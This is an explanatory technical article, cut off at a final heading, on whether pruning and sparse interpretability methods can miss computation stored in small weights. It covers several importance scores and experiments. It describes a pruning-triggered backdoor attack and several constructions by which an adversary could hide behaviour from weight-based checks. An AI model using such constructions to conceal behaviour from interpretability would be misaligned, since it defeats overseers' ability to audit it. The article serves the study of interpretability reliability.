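# Can computation hide in the small weights that sparse interpretations leave out?

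## Small weights, pruning and sparse interpretation

A neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them, too many for anyone to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how networks work, therefore tend to keep the large weights or strong connections and treat the rest as negligible. Engineers do much the same to make networks cheaper to run. Whether the researchers' explanation can be trusted depends on whether the part they left out, the discarded set, can also contain behaviour, either because of ordinary training or because someone put it there on purpose.

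### Weights, layers and the loss

The basic unit of a network multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, and adds another learned number, the bias. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and their sum plus the bias is 0.87. The largest weight makes the smallest contribution because its input is small. Weight magnitude, the absolute value of a single weight, does not take the input into account.

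A layer is a set of such units that receive the same inputs. If we add a second unit with weights −0.1, −0.15 and 0.7 and no bias, the layer has a weight matrix with two rows, one per unit, and three columns, one per input. On the inputs above, the second unit's sum is −0.07. Layers usually pass their sums through a nonlinear function. The simplest common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so with ReLU this layer outputs 0.87 and 0. If we then set the two smallest weights in the matrix, −0.1 and −0.15, to zero, the second unit's sum and output both become 0.07.

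Most current language models are transformers, which alternate layers like this one with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Multiplying the matrix through which one layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer reads gives a table of virtual weights, which are direct connection strengths between units that may be many layers apart.

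A normalisation step rescales the stream before a layer reads it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the two usual forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each. RMSNorm, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes as the usual replacement, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Leaving the learned scale aside, RMSNorm turns both (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.06, 0.01) into roughly (1.10, 1.32, 0.22). The layer's input therefore depends on the proportions of the stream and hardly at all on its overall size.

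At the end, a last matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Softmax gives the fifth option a probability of 0.74 and the runner-up 0.10. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, here 2.0. Training makes the correct next token more probable by adjusting the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In this example, the loss is 0.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the fifth option is correct and 2.3 nats if the runner-up is. Perplexity, which many pruning papers report, is the exponential of the average loss.

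### Three places where small things drop out

The crudest method is to apply a threshold to the weights themselves. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, and magnitude pruning chooses those with the smallest absolute values. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) describes the general procedure as giving every weight an importance score, then zeroing the weights that score below a cut-off. The user picks the sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero. A common target is 50% for methods that do no retraining.

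In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply a magnitude threshold during training, zeroing all but the largest entries of every weight matrix after each update. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand. No computation can hide in the zeroed weights, because the network runs without them. But the next stage does leave out parts of the network that runs. There, they explain a particular behaviour by finding its circuit, a small subnetwork meant to account for it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, or reads and writes of one channel of the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. For each of 20 small Python-completion tasks, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, with every other node frozen at its average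 activation over the training text. Removing or replacing parts to see what changes is called ablation, and the choice of replacement matters. One circuit, which decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 fall outside the explanation.

Diagrams that draw only the strongest connections discard far more. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's feedforward layers with features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, each active feature becomes a node, and the edge from one feature to another is the source's activation times the virtual weight between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, rescale the edges entering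 each node so that they sum to one, and add up each node's influence on the output along every path. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. They call the thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph a manageable size. The cut-off therefore partly reflects how much a person can take in, and it doesn't bound the effect of the missing edges.

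### Three importance scores

For the weight Wᵢⱼ that connects input j to output i, magnitude pruning uses the score |Wᵢⱼ| and needs no data.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies the magnitude by the size of the input:

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a calibration text, which was 128 sequences in the experiments. The reason for using this norm was an earlier finding that a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

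The third score comes from Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*. They treat pruning as a separate problem for each layer: choose which weights to zero, and new values for the survivors, so that the layer's outputs on the calibration text change as little as possible in squared distance. The score is

|Wᵢⱼ|² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where X has one row per calibration token and one column per input, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With λ at zero, this is the squared error that remains after zeroing the weight and letting the other weights in its row compensate as well as they can. Sun and colleagues show that if one also ignores the correlations between inputs, by keeping only the diagonal of XᵀX, the formula collapses to the square of Wanda's score and ranks the weights identically.

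The unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 is enough to distinguish the three. Suppose λ is zero and the calibration text supplies the input vectors (4, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5).

| Weight | Norm of its input | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.47 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 2.83 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.203 |

If one weight must be dropped, magnitude pruning drops the 0.2, Wanda drops the 0.9, and the SparseGPT score picks the 0.3. The first two inputs rise and fall together, so raising the 0.2 to 0.38 makes up for most of the missing 0.3 and reduces the squared error from 0.72 to 0.072. (For speed, the actual SparseGPT algorithm adjusts only weights in later columns, so it approximates this.) A low score of this kind means that other weights can compensate for the weight's removal. The weight may still contribute to the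 original network's computation, which is important to someone who wants to explain that network.

The example is contrived to make the scores disagree. On real models Egashira and colleagues find that they correlate heavily.

Which weights get pruned also depends on which are ranked together. Magnitude pruning commonly ranks all the weights in a layer together, Wanda ranks them separately for each output, and SparseGPT works through blocks of 128 columns. If we prune a third of the weights in the earlier two-unit layer by magnitude, ranking the whole layer together removes −0.1 and −0.15, both from the second unit, whereas ranking each unit's weights separately removes 0.2 from the first unit and −0.1 from the second.

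### What "negligible" can mean

People who discard a set of weights usually call it negligible, which can mean at least four different things. Each is a claim about the whole set, because removing several weights together may do harm even if removing any one of them would not.

A set of weights is *small in size* if every weight in it has a magnitude below some threshold. Anyone with the weights can check this in seconds, but it is only loosely connected to behaviour, partly because magnitude depends on how the network is written down. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the learned scale in a normalisation layer can be folded into the weight matrix that follows. Halving a scale factor and doubling the weights applied to its output changes the magnitudes but leaves the network's function the same.

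*Small in average effect* means that removing the set changes the output little, averaged over some body of text. Frantar and Alistarh use this sense when they report 60% sparsity with "negligible increase in perplexity" on two models of about 175 billion parameters each, which amounts to ignoring more than 100 billion weights. Whether a set counts as small in this sense depends on the text and the measure used. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* distinguishes a weight's effectiveness, which is how far it moves the output probabilities, from its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. A weight can be both effective and harmful. The result also depends on which part of the output is compared. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, estimate the subgraph of a given size that best approximates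 a full model. They find that a small subgraph can reconstruct the head of the output distribution, that is, the likeliest next tokens, which is an easier test than matching the whole distribution.

Average loss can also hide rare failures. Suppose that removing a set of weights destroys a behaviour that matters on one token in a million, and that the loss on each such token rises by 10 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.00001 nats, which no pruning benchmark would detect.

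*Small in effect on every input* closes that gap by bounding the worst case. For instance, if removing the set moves every logit by less than half the margin on some input, the model's top answer on that input cannot change. The claim is that something like this holds for all inputs. Testing alone will not establish it, because even a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, tiny by current standards, allows about 10³⁶ different ten-token prompts. A bound that holds on every input also holds for any average over inputs, but the converse is false.

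*Small even if an adversary chose the weights* is a claim about the method of discarding weights rather than about one network. It requires that, whatever weights someone supplies, any set of them that passes the method's check has a small effect on every input. A valid proof about one particular network holds no matter who made the network, so the difference from the worst-case claim matters when the evidence is indirect. For example, if a magnitude threshold worked on fifty ordinary models, that is only weak evidence that it will work on a model an adversary built with the threshold in mind.

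### Behaviour left by training and behaviour placed on purpose

When nobody is deliberately hiding computation, training to lower the loss still need not keep useful computation in large weights or useless connections small. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies this case directly in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. It examines interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist only because many features have to share a small residual stream, and which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's task. If these weights are common, strong connections can mislead someone interpreting the model, as weak ones can.

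An attacker can choose which weights hold a behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition is met, and in the attack by Egashira and colleagues that condition is pruning. The attacker computes Wanda scores for a model and trains harmful behaviour into the highest-scoring half of the weights, then trains a small set of the lowest-scoring weights, between 1% and 5% of the total, to cancel it. The model looks benign until a user prunes it, which removes the cancelling weights and exposes the harmful behaviour. The attacker does not need to know which of the three scores the user will choose, because the scores overlap so much.

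Here, the model's good behaviour depends on its low-scoring weights, so someone who interpreted only the high-scoring weights would be studying a different model from the one that runs. Egashira and colleagues set this up deliberately, so their result shows that low-scoring weights can carry behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

Whether computation can hide in small weights is therefore two questions, depending on where the network came from. For a network from ordinary training, the question is whether discarded weights that are small, or have little effect on average, also have little effect on the inputs that matter, including rare ones. For a network from a source we have reason to distrust, the question is whether any practical check on the discarded weights is still reliable when someone has chosen the weights to pass it.

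## Theory: how small weights can have large effects

A weight's effect depends on the size of its input, the other weights around it, and the scale on which the network happens to represent a unit's activity, as well as on its magnitude. Any of the first three can compensate for a weight being 100 times smaller, so simple arithmetic is enough to construct a network in which small weights perform most of the computation.

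### Large inputs

A weight of 0.01 on an input of 100 adds 1 to a unit's sum, twice as much as a weight of 0.5 on an input of 1. Inputs this uneven are normal in language models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations, which are exceptionally large values in a few channels, as pervasive. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports values of about 6,000 in a GPT model, 2,000 in a small vision transformer and 15,000 in ResNet18, an image classifier. Within the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families of language models, the largest activations grow with model size.

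Normalisation doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 channels, one at 6,000 and the rest at about 1. RMSNorm divides everything by about 94, which leaves 64 in the large channel and 0.011 in each of the others. Ignoring the learned scale, a weight of 0.01 on the large channel contributes 0.64, and a weight of 0.5 on an ordinary channel contributes 0.005. If the large channel has about the same value on every prompt, the small weight acts like a bias, and deleting it shifts the unit's input by about 0.64 each time.

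Mao and colleagues find that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward layer controls whether massive activations appear. The layer's output contains them once the value in that channel is extreme enough. A weight that writes to this channel could therefore have a much larger effect than its size suggests, if its contribution pushes the value past that threshold.

### Many aligned weights

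Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each either plus or minus 1, and 10,000 weights of magnitude 0.001. If the sign of every weight matches the sign of its input, every product is +0.001 and the sum is 10. If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.1 in magnitude (the standard deviation is 0.001 times the square root of 10,000). If only 52.5% of the signs match, the sum is still 0.5, as much as a single weight of 0.5 contributes on an input of 1. Random signs give a sum of 0.5 or more about once in 3.5 million tries.

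Gradient training can produce this arrangement in a single step. For a unit that sums its inputs, the gradient for each weight is the error signal at the unit times that weight's input. One step on one example therefore moves all 10,000 weights by the same small amount, with signs that depend on the example's inputs. If each weight changes by only 0.001, the unit's response to that example changes by 10, while its response to an unrelated example changes by about 0.1.

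### Rescaling

The size of a ReLU unit's weights depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, we can divide the unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the network's function. Suppose the earlier unit, with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and an output of 0.87, feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.4. It contributes 0.87 × 0.4 = 0.348. After rescaling, the incoming weights are 0.002, 0.003 and 0.009, the bias is 0.005, the output is 0.0087 and the outgoing weight is 40, so the contribution is still 0.348.

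Rescaling one unit makes some weights small but others large, so a weight of 40 might reveal the rescaling. If the network has spare width, we can avoid the large weight by replacing the unit with 10,000 identical copies, each with the incoming weights and bias divided by 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.004. Together the copies still contribute 10,000 × 0.0087 × 0.004 = 0.348, and every incoming and outgoing weight is now 100 times smaller than in the original. We therefore can't bound the combined effect of the weights below a magnitude threshold unless we also know how many there are.

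Transformers allow the same rescaling in several places, which Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, sets out. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses a value matrix to read information from the stream and an output matrix to write it back. Between the two, the head only takes weighted averages over positions, so the contribution of a head is

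P (X W_V) W_O

where X holds the inputs and P the averaging weights (biases omitted). Multiplying W_V by c and dividing W_O by c cancels out. A value weight of 0.4 and an output weight of 0.5 can become 0.004 and 50, with the product still 0.2. The query and key matrices, which determine P, also enter only through their product, so the same exchange works there.

Many current models use gated feed-forward layers of a type called SwiGLU. One unit in such a layer computes

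d · SiLU(g) · u

where g and u are weighted sums of the inputs from two separate matrices, d is the outgoing weight, and SiLU(g) is g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), a smooth relative of ReLU. If g is 2, u is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the result is 0.264. The u matrix enters linearly, so dividing it by 100 and multiplying d by 100 changes nothing. The gate has no such freedom: SiLU(2) is 1.76, but 100 × SiLU(0.02) is only 1.01.

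These changes also happen in practice. Kim points out that some methods for quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) rescale adjacent layers to even out their ranges, without changing the function. A compression tool may therefore have set the weight magnitudes in a downloaded model.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, measured how this rescaling affects pruning. They trained a ResNet18 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They then multiplied each channel between paired layers by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, and divided by the same factor in the next layer. After pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained, so the rescaling could affect the final network only through the choice of which weights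 to keep.

| Weights pruned | Magnitude, original scales | Magnitude, random scales | Path-magnitude, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 66.5% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

The unpruned network had a test accuracy of 67.7%. At 80% pruning, two networks that had computed the same function before pruning differed by more than 50 points in test accuracy because they had expressed that function with different weights. Gonon and colleagues designed a score called path-magnitude to ignore such differences.

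### Scores from the curvature of the loss

Rather than guess at importance from size, we can ask how much the loss rises when a weight goes to zero. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, answered this at the end of the 1980s with a Taylor expansion. If we change the weights by small amounts δwᵢ, the loss E changes by

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ

plus terms of higher order. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along i changes as weight j moves. Together the h's form a matrix called the Hessian, H.

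Le Cun and colleagues make three approximations. Training has reached a minimum, so the slopes are zero. The higher-order terms are small enough to drop. And the cross terms, those with i ≠ j, are negligible, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each. Deleting weight i means δwᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves

½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

as its score. A small weight in a steep direction can outrank a large weight in a flat one: a weight of 0.01 with a curvature of 10,000 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.125.

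The test network read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters by this score raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion was so much worse that its curve did not fit on the same plot. For up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, the sum of the scores predicted the rise in error well. Past that point the prediction fell short, partly because of the neglected cross terms.

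For the 10,000 aligned weights, the sum greatly underestimates the effect of deleting them all. Suppose we train on a single example for which the correct output is 10, with half the squared error as the loss. Every hᵢᵢ is 1, so each weight scores 0.0000005, and the predicted increase in loss is 0.005. The actual increase is 50, because the output drops from 10 to 0, and the cross terms account for the whole difference between the two figures.

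Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), kept the cross terms and also let the other weights adjust. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change δw that makes ½ δwᵀHδw as small as possible while bringing weight q to zero. With e_q for the vector that has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, the constraint is e_qᵀδw + w_q = 0. A Lagrange multiplier μ turns this into

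Hδw + μe_q = 0, so δw = −μH⁻¹e_q

and the constraint then gives μ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq. Putting δw back into the quadratic form gives the rise in loss:

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

A two-weight example shows the effect of the adjustment. Suppose the weights are 1.0 and 0.6, their curvatures are 1 and 4, and the cross term is 1.6. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.6, which increases the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.36 = 0.72. Optimal Brain Damage deletes the 1.0, which increases the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also deletes the 1.0 but raises the 0.6 to 1.0 to compensate, so the loss increases by only 0.18.

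The scores now used to prune large language models are local versions of these. If the loss is half the squared change in one layer's output, H is XᵀX. Optimal Brain Damage then gives half the square of Wanda's score, and Optimal Brain Surgeon gives half of SparseGPT's (with λ at zero). Magnitude pruning is the special case that assumes equal curvature in every direction and no cross terms. Hassibi and Stork found this assumption false on every problem they studied.

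Their clearest case is a network for XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden units, one output unit and nine weights including biases, and training brought its error to zero. Each of the three methods then removed one weight. Magnitude pruning removed a weight into the output unit, Optimal Brain Damage removed one into the second hidden unit, and Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight into that same hidden unit. After Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusted the remaining weights, its network still computed XOR perfectly. The other two networks did not, and further gradient training could not repair them.

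The smallest weight in that network was therefore indispensable, while a larger one was not. When Hassibi and Stork trained from other starting points, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage were sometimes correct, and Optimal Brain Surgeon always was. But a nine-weight network has few weights to spare, and retraining a larger one can adjust more weights to make up for those deleted. Le Cun and colleagues deleted 60% of their digit network's parameters and recovered almost all of its performance by retraining. As with SparseGPT's compensation, this recovery doesn't mean that the deleted weights did nothing in the original network.

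### Scores that survive rescaling

A score meant to describe what a network does should not change when we express the same function with different weights. Gonon and colleagues prove that the exact Optimal Brain Damage score meets this requirement when weights are rescaled. Multiplying a weight by c divides its curvature by c², so the product of the curvature and the squared weight stays the same. A common shortcut fails the requirement because it estimates the curvatures from a single product of the Hessian with a random vector of plus and minus ones, which mixes in cross terms that scale differently.

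Wanda also selects the same weights after the rescalings above, although it was not designed to. Dividing a unit's incoming weights by 100 lowers all their scores by the same factor, and Wanda only compares weights into the same unit, so their ranking doesn't change. The outgoing weights are multiplied by 100 but their input is divided by 100, so their scores stay the same. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are unaffected for similar reasons, because their edges include the activation and are normalised at each node. The raw virtual weights can change if they start or end at a rescaled unit.

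A weight's path-magnitude, the score in the last column of the table, is a sum over every path through the network that uses the weight. Each path contributes the product of the absolute values of its weights. In the example with the outgoing weight of 0.4, the path through the weight of 0.2 contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 before rescaling and 0.002 × 40 = 0.08 after. The score needs no data and comes with a bound on the effect of deletion, but it doesn't cover attention. Because it adds absolute values, it also counts paths that cancel and paths that are never active together.

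Work from 2026 extends the idea to other scores. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling doesn't change the ranking of ReLU units when each unit's activation variance is multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights, whereas rescaling units independently can produce any ranking by variance alone. Kim proves the corresponding result for raw gradient size, which some methods use to rank attention heads. In the most extreme case, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Ranking by gradient size selected different heads for 4 of the 22 deletions, and the pruned versions scored 50.9% and 94.8%. Multiplying each gradient's size by the size of its weights removed the disagreement about which heads matter, as did balancing the paired matrices first.

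Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, start from the Fisher information, which measures how fast a model's output probabilities change as a parameter moves. They score a weight by the distance, measured this way, between the current model and a model with that weight at zero. In the simplest approximation the distance is

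√I_kk · |w_k|

where I_kk is the Fisher information for weight k. Half its square is the Optimal Brain Damage score with Fisher information in place of curvature. On two small image networks and two datasets, scores from this family beat magnitude in all four combinations. Fisher information alone, without the weight's size, did worse than magnitude in three of the four. Size is informative, then, but only once we know what a unit of size is worth in a given direction.

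A score that is unaffected by rescaling can still be wrong. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines measures that assess a layer using only its weights, and proves that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network can make several of them, including the usual matrix norms, arbitrarily large or small. Rescaling doesn't affect one popular measure, an exponent fitted to the spread of a weight matrix's eigenvalues. But in the paper's experiments, resetting certain layers of trained networks to their initial random values often preserved accuracy while moving the exponent far outside the range that supposedly marks a well-trained layer.

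### Redundant and cancelling weights

Suppose part of a network computes min(1, a + b), and on some input a and b are both 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. A ReLU unit can implement this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and a and b can each be a weight of 0.01 times an input of 100.

The curvature scores also miss this pair. At a + b = 2 the ReLU is off, so the slope, the curvature and the cross term are all zero. A second-order expansion around this point therefore predicts that removing both weights won't change the loss. The prediction is wrong because the expansion only describes the loss near the trained weights, and deletion moves a weight all the way to zero. Removing weights in sequence and measuring the loss each time would expose this pair, but finding all such pairs would be much harder, since a million weights form about 500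 billion pairs. A network could also have three weights that back each other up, and testing pairs would miss those.

Weights can also cancel each other out. If the network adds a = 5 and b = −5, removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the sum by 5. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a natural case, in which a token's position reaches one feature by two routes whose contributions add up to a roughly constant value. Looking at only one route wrongly suggests that the feature depends heavily on position. The pruning attack by Egashira and colleagues uses deliberate cancellation, storing the cancelling part where pruning will remove it. Removing all the discarded weights together can therefore have little effect even if removing some of them separately would have a large one, and the reverse is also possible.

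### Rare inputs

A small rise in average loss can hide rare but large failures. If the average rises by 0.01 nats, the correct token's probability might have fallen from 90% to 89.1% everywhere, or it might have fallen from 90% to 0.004% on one token in 1,000 (a 10-nat rise in that token's loss) and not changed on the rest.

A unit with effects this concentrated is easy to build from the aligned weights. Suppose a unit has 10,000 incoming weights of magnitude 0.001, a bias of −5 and a ReLU. If each input is randomly +1 or −1, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the unit switches on only if the sum is more than 50 standard deviations above its mean of zero. If every input matches the sign of its weight, the sum is 10 and the unit outputs 5. The unit responds only when more than 75% of the signs match.

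If the calibration text doesn't contain the pattern, every data-based score above misses this unit. Its output is zero throughout the text, so Wanda gives its outgoing weight a score of zero. Small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss, so their curvature is zero too. A larger calibration text helps only if it contains the pattern. Magnitude pruning, which ignores the data, might keep the outgoing weight, but the copying trick from the rescaling example can make that weight small.

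### Possible constructions and ordinary training

All these examples are existence proofs. They rule out any general argument that small weights must be unimportant, and they show what an adversary could do. For instance, an adversary could rescale a unit with one multiplication and one division, without any training. Experiments are needed to determine how often ordinary training produces such arrangements, and the answer differs between the mechanisms.

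Large inputs are common, and Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that they matter for pruning. The researchers removed half the weights of LLaMA 7B, a language model that averaged 60.0% on seven tasks. The average fell to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda, which also takes input size into account. Part of the gap between the two methods may arise because Wanda ranks weights separately for each output, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of input size.

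Extreme rescaling seems rare in networks that nobody has tampered with. Kim examined eight public models and found that the paired matrices in attention heads needed scale factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance them, so their norms differed by a factor of about 1.4 at most. Gonon and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since pruning by magnitude worked as well as pruning by path-magnitude until they rescaled the network. One likely reason is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.2 for the pair 0.2 and 0.4 but 1,600 for the equivalent pair 0.002 and 40, so the penalty strongly favors pairs of similar size. Even so, mild rescaling in one of Kim's tests changed which heads a gradient ranking deleted and opened an accuracy gap of 17.9 percentage points.

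The arithmetic does not show how often aligned sums, redundant pairs or units that respond only to rare patterns occur. Estimating this requires removing small weights from trained networks and measuring which behaviours break.

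## Trained models: what breaks when small weights are removed, and where training writes

Many pruning papers report only average scores. Experiments that compare easy and hard tasks give a better idea of which abilities depend on a trained model's small weights.

### The Junk DNA experiments

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argue that the smallest weights of a pretrained language model hold knowledge that difficult tasks require. The name comes from stretches of the genome that biologists once took to be useless. The researchers deleted the smallest weights in steps and compared the damage on easier and harder tasks. They varied difficulty in six ways:

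| What varies | Test and model | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | GLUE, RoBERTa-Base | Most data | Least data |
| Answer options | MMLU, Vicuna-7B | 2 | 4 |
| Text supplied with the question | TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B | Short passage around the answer | No text |
| Worked examples in the prompt | MMLU, Vicuna-7B | 5 | 0 |
| Model's shortfall against humans | Three tests, Vicuna-13B | PIQA (17.5%) | OpenBookQA (60.4%) |
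| Form of the answer | MMLU and FreebaseQA, Vicuna-7B | Multiple choice | Naming a fact |

(GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Both model families are old by current standards.)

On the easier versions, Yin and colleagues could delete 10% to 15% of the weights at once without much loss. With five worked examples in the prompt, the MMLU score held up until 14% of the weights were gone, but with no examples it fell sooner. As they deleted more weights, the relative loss grew faster on harder tasks. Wanda and SparseGPT, which use better importance scores than magnitude, showed the same pattern and helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

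Some of this pattern may come from how the tests measure difficulty. The relative loss is the drop in score divided by the full model's score, with no correction for guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% with two answer options and 50% with four. If pruning reduced it to random guessing, it would score 50% and 25%, so the relative loss would be 29% on the easy version and 50% on the hard one, even though the model had lost all its ability on both. The first setting has a different problem, because a model with less fine-tuning data has a harder task but also less data for repairing the damage from pruning.

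The claim that the damage is irreparable rests on a comparison of four ways to fine-tune RoBERTa:

- train all the weights
- train only the large weights, and freeze the small ones at their original values
- delete the small weights, and train the rest
- delete the small weights, but let them grow back during training

The first two did better than the last two. Letting the weights grow back did not make up for losing their original values. But fine-tuning uses a small dataset for one task, which may not contain what the model learned from its much larger pretraining text. Le Cun and colleagues' digit network recovered from heavy pruning, but it could be retrained on its original task. Fine-tuning didn't repair the damage to RoBERTa, but more pretraining might.

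Yin and colleagues could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights on three easier tasks, and up to 70% on three harder ones, without losing performance. Training mostly didn't have to change the small weights, even though they had to be present.

Performance declined more steadily under pruning than under quantisation. The rank correlation between compression and damage was at least 0.975 for pruning in all seven conditions the researchers tabulated, but ranged from 0.316 to 0.872 for GPTQ, a common quantisation method. They conclude that pruning separates hard tasks from easy ones in a way that quantisation does not. However, the quantisation correlations rise with difficulty, from 0.666 with two answer options to 0.872 with four, and from 0.316 with the shortest passage to 0.799 with no text. An easy task that hardly degrades will give a noisy ranking, so we would also expect these numbers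 if quantisation hurt hard tasks more.

Quantisation also rounds the smallest weights to zero, so comparing it with deleting small weights does not isolate the effect of removing them. On a simple 4-bit grid, a group of weights whose largest member is 0.8 has steps of 0.1, so every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude becomes zero. If the weights in a group of 128 follow a bell curve, about 14% of them round to zero, which is close to the share that Yin and colleagues found they could delete for easy tasks. Quantisation also shifts the remaining weights slightly.

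### Small networks that barely need them

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained tiny networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, then deleted the smallest weights without retraining. For 0 and 1, most of the networks showed no discernible drop in score after losing 99% of their weights. A network with 24 hidden units has 18,840 weights, so about 190 were enough to preserve its score, as far as the test could detect. For 4 and 9, which look more alike, the drop was still only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in several cases moderate pruning slightly improved the score. Larger drops appeared mainly above 95% sparsity, in networks that were barely big enough for their task before pruning.

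These networks have unusually many weights they don't need, partly because the border of a digit image is almost always blank and the weights connected to those pixels do nothing useful. Still, the result rules out the claim that small weights are generally indispensable. It may also help explain the Junk DNA pattern, since how much a network could lose depended on how much capacity it had beyond what its task required.

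Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained networks with 64 hidden units, from 100 random starting points, to tell apart either an easy pair of digits (0 and 7) or a hard pair (7 and 9). As they deleted small weights, accuracy fell much faster on the hard pair, in agreement with Yin and colleagues. But adding random noise to every weight, large and small, also hurt the hard pair more, so the hard task was more sensitive to damage in general.

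They also replaced every weight with its sign, so that 0.001 and 0.5 both became 1. The hard-pair network's accuracy dropped to roughly chance. Deleting the originally smallest weights then restored much of its accuracy, but deleting weights at random or largest-first did not. The small weights were harmful here because binarising had made them as influential as the large ones, and many of their signs were probably noise. Flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights before binarising also helped. Jankowski and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that the weakest weights are the most critical.

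### Reasoning in current models

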